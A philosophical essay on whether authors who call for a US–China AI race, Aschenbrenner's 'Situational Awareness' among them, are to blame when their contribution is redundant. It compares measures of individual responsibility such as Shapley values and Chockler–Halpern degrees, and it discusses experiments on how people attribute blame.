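In Gunnemyr and Touborg's general account of blame, a person is blameworthy for something if and only if her poor quality of will was a cause of it. A poor quality of will is, roughly, too little concern for what matters, whether out of malice or indifference. For example, if Suzy throws a stone and breaks an elderly couple's window because she wants to upset them, her ill will is a cause of both the throw and the broken glass, so she is to blame for both. A person can also be to blame for something he never intended, such as forgetting his best friend's birthday because he doesn't care enough.

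They add two refinements that matter for essays. First, blame is always for one thing rather than a better alternative. If a cook leaves out some of the ingredients because she is busy with her phone, the chili may still be tasty, but she is to blame for its not being tastier. A critic can likewise blame someone for a race that is hastier than it had to be, without claiming that all competition with China is bad. Second, the lack of concern must match the outcome. If the old man sees the broken window and dies of a heart attack, Suzy isn't to blame for his death, as long as she cares as she should about whether people live or die and wanted only to upset him.

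Under this account, a redundant act can still be a cause if a real process connects it to the outcome and it made the outcome harder to prevent. Gunnemyr and Touborg answer Ann's defence by pointing out that her neighbours, Beth and Claire, can each say the same. Ann's excuse treats Beth's indifference as fixed, but Beth's excuse treats it as something that might have been different, so we can't accept both. They conclude that we should ask what would have happened if any or all of the three had cared enough, and by that test each owner's indifference is a cause of the collapse.

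### Nora, Victor and Paula

Nora writes that America must crush China in AI because it will get her on television. She has read that a race could lead developers to skimp on safety, and she doesn't care. She is to blame for publishing the essay. If it persuaded anyone who helped cause dangerous haste, then on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account she is also to blame for the haste, even if other writers would have produced it without her. If nobody read the essay, she is to blame only for writing it. And if the race makes everyone safer, she can't be to blame for it, since there is no bad outcome to blame her for. That wouldn't make her a better person. Gunnemyr separates whether someone is a bad person from what she is blameworthy for.

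Victor sincerely believes that China will reach superintelligence first unless someone alerts Washington, and that this outcome would be worse than a race. Because he wrote out of concern for people's safety, he isn't to blame for the race, even if his essay alone started it. Talbert reaches a similar verdict, reasoning that we have no grounds to resent someone whose motives and regard for others we find acceptable.

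But a sincere belief can itself result from not caring enough. Gunnemyr and Touborg describe a man who plans a golfing weekend and never considers visiting his injured daughter in hospital. Victor would be like this man if he never thought to find out what the Chinese government was actually building. Torpman makes the related point that people who put themselves in a state of ignorance are to blame for doing so.

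Aschenbrenner, who argued at length that a long American lead was the safest course, is much closer to Victor than to Nora. The investment fund he launched alongside the essay is a fair reason to look harder at his motives, but people often put money into what they sincerely believe. A more promising criticism is that he should have doubted his picture of China's aims more. Critics would still have to show that he didn't care enough to check, not merely that he was wrong.

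Even a blameless author may owe something. Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if the driver felt only what a bystander feels, and we expect him to want to make amends. If Victor learned that his essay had led officials to cut safety testing, he ought to feel something similar, and perhaps help the people trying to restore it. Defenders can then say that he owes more than someone who never wrote about China, without saying that he did wrong. The comparison doesn't apply if his essay had no effect.

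Paula is the hardest to judge. She thinks a race would be a catastrophe, but a magazine offers her a good fee for an article in favour of one, and she accepts only because she is sure that nobody in power reads the magazine. If she has excellent grounds for being sure, she may care about the danger as much as she should. She then isn't to blame for the race, even if a senator happens to read the article and changes his vote. But the risk is negligible only if she is nearly certain, and a fee makes it tempting to feel certain too soon. If she settled on the convenient belief without checking, she wrote the article because she cared too little about the danger.

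Paula also wrongs her readers, whatever the US government does, because she urges them to support something she dreads. That would be a reason to blame her even if almost no one read the article.

Paula's excuse was at least her actual reason for going ahead. In one of Frankfurt's earlier cases, someone threatens a man who has his own reasons for doing what the threat demands. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, the case shows that a threat excuses a person only if it is what motivates him. Nora can't use Paula's excuse, because she would have written the same essay even if she had expected every senator to read it.

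### Hoping to matter, then pleading that it didn't

Most people who write about policy want to change it. When such an author later says her essay could never have made a difference, it is fair to ask why she wrote it. Nobody sensibly spends months appealing to officials while certain that none will be persuaded. Aschenbrenner evidently thought his appeal might persuade someone.

That shows what he believed in June 2024, but not what happened afterwards. Many Washington reports were meant to change the country and didn't. A critic who quotes an author's ambitions as proof of her influence makes the same kind of mistake as someone who convicts Georg of murder because he was trying to commit one. An author can say without contradiction that she hoped to persuade people and failed. She contradicts herself only if she also says she knew all along that she would fail.

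Aschenbrenner has a more consistent defense. He predicted that the government would end up running an AGI project in any case, so he could say he wrote to influence how the project went, for instance by getting laboratories to guard their secrets. He could then deny, without contradiction, that he expected to start a race. But he couldn't also say he thought the terms of the race were beyond his influence, because he was trying to change them.

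What an author knows beforehand can change what she has reason to do. The man who walked past didn't know about the sharks, so although they spare him blame for the death, they don't excuse his decision. Someone who did know about them would have a good reason to stay on the beach, and we wouldn't blame her for staying. Similarly, an author with strong evidence that her essay will be redundant may reasonably give less weight to the harm it could do, although she still has to be honest with her readers.

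People can't have been guided by evidence, found only later, that their actions were redundant. If a historian found a draft of the commission's AGI recommendation dated May 2024, it would be strong evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay didn't prompt the proposal, much as the autopsy cleared the man who fired alongside the sniper. But it wouldn't show how carefully Aschenbrenner weighed the danger before he published, because he had never seen the draft.

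## How much blame falls to one author among many

Suppose historians establish that Aschenbrenner's essay helped persuade the commission to call for an AGI programme, that the call did harm, and that enough other people were making the same case for the commission to have made the call without him. Suppose also that he was careless about the danger, so he can't plead good faith. Under premise 1, he would still bear no blame for the call. A critic who rejects premise 1 has to say how much blame Aschenbrenner bears. "Some" is too vague, since it could mean nearly as much as if he had acted alone or too little to mention.

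Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed ways to quantify one contribution among many. These methods are easiest to compare in the lake case, where Tom and fifty others each tip in a load of waste and forty loads are enough to drown Robinson.

### Five ways to score Tom's load

The simplest method is to take away Tom's load and see what changes. Robinson drowns anyway, so Tom scores 0 for difference-making.

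The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's result among its members. To apply it here, we imagine the fifty-one people tipping their loads one at a time in a random order, and we assign the whole result to whoever tips the fortieth load. A person's Shapley value is the chance of being that person. Since all the loads are the same size, everyone has the same chance, so Tom's value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

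The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern measure how close a person came to making a difference. Their degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of changes that would have made the person's act pivotal. Tom's load would have been pivotal if exactly thirty-nine others had tipped theirs. Fifty others did, so eleven of them would have had to not tip their loads, and Tom's degree of responsibility is 1/12, or about 0.08.

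Barry and Øverland use the chance that Tom is among the people whose waste actually flooded the island. If the loads go in one after another in an unknown order, the first forty do the damage, and Tom's chance of being among them is 40/51, or about 0.78. The NESS test gives only a yes or a no, and Tom's load passes.

If two hundred people tip their loads and forty are still enough, Tom's Shapley value is 1/200. His degree of responsibility is 1/161, because 160 of the others would have had to stay at home for his load to be pivotal. His chance of being among the first forty is 40/200.

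| Measure | 51 shovellers | 200 shovellers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | 0 | 0 | Whether Robinson would have lived without Tom's load |
| Shapley value | 0.02 | 0.005 | Tom's share of the result, if everyone's shares must add up to one |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 0.08 | 0.006 | How close Tom's load came to making a difference |
| Chance of belonging to the set that did the harm | 0.78 | 0.2 | How likely it is that Tom's load helped to flood the island |
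| NESS test | Yes | Yes | Whether Tom's load was a cause |

Only the Shapley values are shares of the blame, because only they add up to 1 across the fifty-one people. Chockler and Halpern's degrees add up to 4.25, and the chances of belonging to the set add up to 40. Reading a 0.78 chance as 78 per cent of the blame for one death would mean blaming the group for forty deaths.

But an equal share is a poor measure of guilt. If it took all fifty-one loads to flood the island, Tom could have saved Robinson by staying at home, yet his Shapley value would still be 1/51. Chockler and Halpern's measure accounts for this by giving Tom a score of 1. Their score falls as the margin of a vote grows, but not simply because more people vote. A voter on the winning side scores 1 in a 5–4 vote and 1/5 in a 9–0 vote, but each of the hundred people who win a vote by 100 to 99 also scores 1, the same as someone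 who decides a matter alone.

### A chance of being among the forty

Barry and Øverland think Tom has a reason to keep his load out of the lake, even when he knows it is redundant, because he risks becoming one of the people who actually drown Robinson. The strength of that reason depends on how bad the harm is and how likely he is to become one of those people by tipping his load.

The reason therefore weakens as more people contribute. If the flood takes forty loads, Tom's probability is 40/40 when thirty-nine others tip theirs, 40/41 when forty do, and 40/42 when forty-one do. The reason gets stronger when the harm requires more people. With fifty-one people tipping, the probability is 1/51 if one load is enough to flood the island, 2/51 if it takes two, and 1 if it takes them all. If Robinson has already drowned, the probability is zero and the reason disappears.

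A person also has less reason to avoid contributing redundantly to a harm than to avoid an equal risk of causing a harm that would not otherwise happen. Suppose Tom points a revolver with fifty-one chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Now suppose he is instead one of fifty-one people tipping waste into the lake when a single load would be enough. Either way, he has a 1 in 51 chance of killing someone. But the stranger would otherwise have lived, whereas Robinson will drown whatever Tom does. Barry and Øverland think the revolver is clearly worse, and it is hard to disagree. The comparison counts against the view, which they attribute to philosophers such as Alvin Goldman and Richard Tuck, that redundancy doesn't weaken a person's reasons at all.

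It therefore takes less to justify a redundant contribution. Tom may tip his load of soil if that is the only way to save someone else's life, even if he will very probably be among those who drown Robinson. He must not do so if Robinson would otherwise survive. Helping Alice tidy her garden isn't a good enough reason in either case. If Tom wants to get rid of the soil so that he can dig up precious stones, Barry and Øverland think he must share the proceeds with the victim or the victim's relatives.

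An author who honestly believes the country is in danger is like the rescuer, and one who writes for a fee is like the man digging for stones. On this view, if the race is harmful, an author who profited from calling for it should give up some of the money even if the call was redundant. This could apply to Aschenbrenner's gains from his investment fund, but only those he owed to the essay.

The proposal works best when people act in turn. If two hundred people tip their loads at the same instant, every load contributes on Barry and Øverland's own analysis, though only a fifth of each is needed. Tom then certainly belongs to the set, so his reason should be at full strength however many others join in. It is odd that so much depends on timing. The texts that persuade a commissioner may also be impossible to put in order, since she can read one in June, think little of it, and remember it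 in September when a colleague makes the same point.

Like Barry and Øverland, *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) tries to answer the sceptic, but it argues that causation is the wrong basis for doing so. The first of its three objections is that some people know they won't be in the set. If all sixty-seven of Kagan's chicken buyers know the total and their place in the queue, then on their account the seventeen who come after the second order have no reason not to buy. Yet many people think it is wrong to vote for an evil politician even when the vote can't matter. Barry and Øverland can reply that such a vote may be wrong for other reasons.

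The second objection is that a small probability is too easy to outweigh. Among thousands of op-eds, each writer's chance of having influenced a particular decision may be so low that a modest fee or a good paragraph about something else would justify publishing. This is a weakness of the proposal, though most op-eds may in fact be that easy to justify.

The third objection is the most serious. If Tom belongs to the set, Robinson still drowns, so it isn't clear why belonging is wrong. Barry and Øverland could answer that Tom changes how and when Robinson dies, perhaps by bringing his death forward a few minutes. But when Mary drives her SUV around the desert for fun, her emissions could at most make countless people very slightly thirstier, which may be too little to matter morally. An essay's effect on the general mood in Washington is more like Mary's drive. If the essay helped persuade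 the commissioner who proposed an AGI programme, its effect was much more concentrated, and the objection is much weaker.

Most authors still have a stronger reason, which is that their own essay may make the difference. Barry and Øverland's proposal is for people who know that their contribution is redundant, and most authors don't know that.

### A debt divides, but blame need not

The philosopher John Nolt estimated the harm that all American greenhouse gas emissions will do and divided it by the number of Americans. He concluded that the average American's emissions would be responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. Barry and Øverland object that any one American could vanish without saving two people, or even one. The average harm per member of a group may be nothing like the harm that any one member does.

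In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit showed how such shares can lead people to do the wrong thing. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. I could be the fourth, but someone else is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people on my own elsewhere. If I credit myself with a quarter of the miners' lives, I save twenty-five people by joining the rescue and only ten by leaving. So I join, and the ten die, although the miners would have been saved without me. Likewise, a critic who assigns Aschenbrenner 2 per cent of the harm done by a race can't conclude that his silence would have prevented 2 per cent of it.

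Shares may be a bad guide beforehand, and using them to measure blame after the fact assumes that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame, so that every extra culprit leaves less for the others. Philosophers call this the pie fallacy. Michael Zimmerman, who denies that luck changes how blameworthy people are, also denies that a person's responsibility shrinks simply because other people are responsible too.

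It is much more natural to treat Tom's blame as depending on what he did and how it was connected with Robinson's death than as his share of a fixed total. Suppose Tom tips his load and fifty small landslides, rather than fifty neighbours, supply the rest. If a fixed total of blame were divided among the people responsible, Tom would bear all of it and be fifty-one times as blameworthy as before. Yet he tipped the same load with the same motives, and it had the same effect on the lake. The neighbours are also to blame, but their blame doesn't reduce his.

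Barry and Øverland make a similar point about a case in which fifty-one people each tip a load into a lake, and all fifty-one loads are needed to flood it and drown Robinson. They doubt that any of the fifty-one, if they all know this, is less to blame than someone who drowns Robinson alone, since each could have saved him by not tipping. Their argument also undermines the idea that a member of a small group must bear more blame than a member of a large one.

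The number of other contributors can still matter indirectly. It may have given Tom good evidence that his load was redundant, or made it harder for him to refuse. His own contribution may also have been small, and people who reject the pie disagree about whether that makes him less responsible. The same problem arises for writers in the ethics of war. According to *Causal contribution in war*, some philosophers hold that civilians who write propaganda articles or make munitions for an unjust war usually contribute too little, or too remotely, to be legitimate targets. The paper replies that these philosophers need a theory of how large a causal contribution is, and offers one. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, rejects the assumption behind any such theory. If she is right, critics can't say that Aschenbrenner caused a race more than a columnist did, though they can still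 say that he was more careless or took a bigger risk.

There may also be no fact about who caused the outcome. Bernstein, in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, imagines six people who could keep zombies out by pushing furniture against a door. Lifting it takes exactly two people, and nobody does. She thinks it is indeterminate which pair caused the deaths that follow. Suppose that all five influences act together on the commissioner, whom any three would have persuaded. If there is likewise no fact about which three persuaded her, then there is no definite set for the essay to belong to, and the problem goes beyond not knowing its chance of belonging.

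Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum, because the payments have to add up to what the victim lost. Barry and Øverland would make the actual contributors pay first. If nobody can tell who they were, everyone who joined in should normally pay equally, since each wrongly took the risk of being a contributor. So Tom may fairly owe 1/51 of the compensation, even though that fraction doesn't measure how badly he behaved. If race rhetoric did harm, its authors could likewise divide the work of repairing it without dividing the blame.

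### Eight people and eight mice

Someone who believes that blame shrinks as a group grows has a motive to join a large one. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they think others' choices have made their own irrelevant to the outcome. They offered 124 participants ten euros each to have a healthy laboratory mouse gassed, and 46.0 per cent accepted. Another 128 participants decided simultaneously in groups of eight. Anyone who accepted got ten euros, and if even one member of a group accepted, eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 per cent of participants accepted, and all eight mice died in every group. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them, but participants learned this only afterwards.

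The group members faced a worse outcome than the individuals did, since a pivotal choice would kill eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent would have had eight mice killed for ten euros if deciding alone. The more likely people thought their own choice was to be decisive, the less often they took the money. Yet 17.9 per cent of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice refused the money.

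Most participants overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. At the experiment's refusal rate of 41.4 per cent, the chance that all seven others refused was about 0.2 per cent, but about half the participants put it above 10 per cent. The excuse that their choice would make no difference was therefore factually stronger than many of them realized, and accurate beliefs would not have improved the outcome for the mice.

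In Falk and Szech's 2017 draft of the study, another 481 people chose between keeping ten euros and giving fifteen to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3 per cent kept it. When the members of a group chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 per cent kept it, and only two of thirty groups made the donation. Once somebody had taken the money, almost nobody after them chose the donation. Writers on AI and China are in a similar position, because they can see what others have already published.

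Participants might have exaggerated how little their own choices mattered to justify taking the money. Falk and Szech therefore paid 87 people who took no part in the decision to predict the results, and these predictions were very similar to the participants' own estimates. But the experiment had simple rules, and an author has much more room for wishful thinking about whether one essay makes a difference in Washington.

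The experiments are most relevant to an author like Paula, who takes a fee to encourage something she dreads. They tell us little about an author who thinks racing is right, since the participants had no reason to believe that the mice were better off dead. They also don't show that the excuse is a bad one. If people do more harm when they accept an excuse, that is a good reason to discourage it in public, but the excuse could still be true. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief at the centre of the fraud at the energy company Enron, thought his own version was true but worthless as an excuse. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

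### How much people punish a redundant vote

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy put 144 students into groups of six to find out whom people blame (*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, 2014). In each group, three members voted publicly, one after another, on how to divide thirty points. They could give everybody five points, or take nine each and leave one each for the three members without a vote. One of the non-voters, chosen at random, could then give up one point to take up to seven points away from the voters.

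When the unequal division won, the punishers took an average of 2.12 points from the voter who completed the majority. They took 1.72 from others who had voted for it before the result was decided, 0.86 from those who voted for it after it had already won, and 0.15 from those who had voted for equality.

Bartling and colleagues call the person who completes the majority pivotal, following Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, who wrote that this member "is given credit for having passed it". But when all three voted for the unequal division, no single vote was needed, because the other two already made a majority. The punishers took 1.50 points from the first voter, 1.85 from the second and 0.86 from the third, for a total of 4.21. When only the first two voted for it, so that both votes were needed, the total was 4.04. The total punishment was therefore about the same whether or not the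 votes were redundant. Each voter who supported the unequal division lost less on average when all three did, as if the punishers were dividing a fixed amount of punishment among them, though the seven-point limit may have encouraged that.

People also punished voters who tried to pass an unequal division and failed. When the first voter chose the unequal division and the other two outvoted her, she lost an average of 1.33 points to punishment, even though everyone had received an equal amount. Hardly any of these punishers can have accepted premise 4, which says that if people aren't to blame for any resulting harm, they aren't to blame for what they tried to do.

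Some voters seem to have tried to avoid blame for casting the deciding vote. Forty-three of the seventy-two always chose the unequal division when they voted last and their vote decided the result. But nine of those forty-three voted for equality when they voted second and the first voter had already chosen the unequal division, probably hoping that the last voter would complete the majority. On average, this earned slightly more than completing the majority themselves, 7.75 points compared with 7.10. An author who wants a race but leaves it to a colleague to publish the call for one is using the same tactic.

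The finding that people give extra punishment to whoever completes a majority may not be reliable. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis, failed to replicate it and found that punishment depended on how unkind a decision was. That result fits better with the view that blame follows a person's motives.

Other experiments suggest that people also consider what might have happened. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments on teams that included complements, who both had to succeed, and substitutes, of whom only one had to. After a loss, people put more blame on a member who had failed if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. Suppose a play needs a lead actor and either of two pianists. If the actor is ready and neither pianist turns up, either pianist could have saved the show,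 but one pianist's absence hardly matters if the actor is missing too. Essays that call for a race are mostly substitutes for one another, while an essay and an official willing to act on it are complements. People who judge this way would blame an author more for writing when a sympathetic commissioner was waiting for an argument.

In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the blame*, participants counted triangles in a team with three computer players and then assigned responsibility for the team's result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the participants' answers better than the other models did. In *Attributing responsibility* (2014), Gerstenberg and Lagnado add that people consider how critical a contribution seemed beforehand.

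These are findings about how people assign blame, which they can do unfairly. If the punishers had taken more points from left-handed voters, nobody would conclude that they deserved it. The punishers had also just lost money to the people they were punishing, which tends to make people less impartial. The experiments do undermine the claim that ordinary people find redundancy a complete excuse, so a defender of premise 1 has to argue that many of them are mistaken.

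### What nobody can measure about the essay

Tom's numbers are exact because the lake example is invented. To calculate the blame for "Situational Awareness" in the same way, a critic would have to know how many voices there were, how many it took to change a policy and how much each one counted, and nobody knows any of these.

An equal share of the blame depends on what we count as a voice. It is about 3 per cent if we count thirty prominent authors, and about 0.03 per cent if we count three thousand op-eds, speeches and company submissions. There is no obvious place to stop counting, since a podcast host who repeats an argument also adds a voice.

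The threshold matters even more for some measures. Suppose thirty authors call for a policy. If five would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each author 0.04, and each has a 0.17 chance of belonging to the set that did the harm. If twenty-nine were needed, the figures are 0.5 and 0.97. In both cases, each author's equal share is 0.03 and each is still redundant.

Equal shares also make little sense when some authors have much more reach than others. Suppose one man tips ten loads into the lake and forty-one others tip one each, so there are still fifty-one loads and forty are enough for the flood. In a random order, his loads complete the flood if between thirty and thirty-nine people go before him, which covers ten of his forty-two possible places. His Shapley value is therefore 10/42, or about 0.24, while each of the others gets about 0.019. An equal share would be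 about 0.024. The flood would still happen without him, because the other forty-one loads are enough. But a contributor with enough reach can be decisive. If he tips twelve loads and only thirty-nine others tip one each, the total is the same, but Robinson would have survived without him.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a strange result in the first of these cases. The man with ten loads scores 1/3, because his waste would be pivotal only if two of the others stayed at home. But each person with one load also scores 1/3, because that load would be pivotal if the man with ten loads and one other person stayed at home. When everyone brought a single load, each scored 1/12. So one very influential author can quadruple the score of every minor one, if we count his silence as a single change. That may be right as a measure of how close each came to making a difference, but nobody would think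 that a columnist becomes more blameworthy because Aschenbrenner has also published.

Nobody has measured how far the essay's influence spread, and small errors in an estimate would matter. *When Small Acts Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) models how a public act spreads through a network. The result depends on r, the product of how many people see a message at each step, how much it stands out, and how many go along with it. If r is below 1, the total effect levels off; at 1 it grows steadily, and above 1 it multiplies. Suppose each person an essay persuades goes on to persuade r others, for ten rounds. With r at 0.9, one persuaded reader leads to a total of about seven, and with r at 1.1, about nineteen. Even a perfect count of persuaded readers would not show how many of them had any power over policy.

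An essay's reach also depends on other people's choices. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay three months after Aschenbrenner published it, and she is responsible for that decision. He wanted influential readers, so he can't call it an accident that he found them, but he couldn't know how many there would be. If blame scales with reach, then a stranger's post in September can make an author more blameworthy for what he wrote in June.
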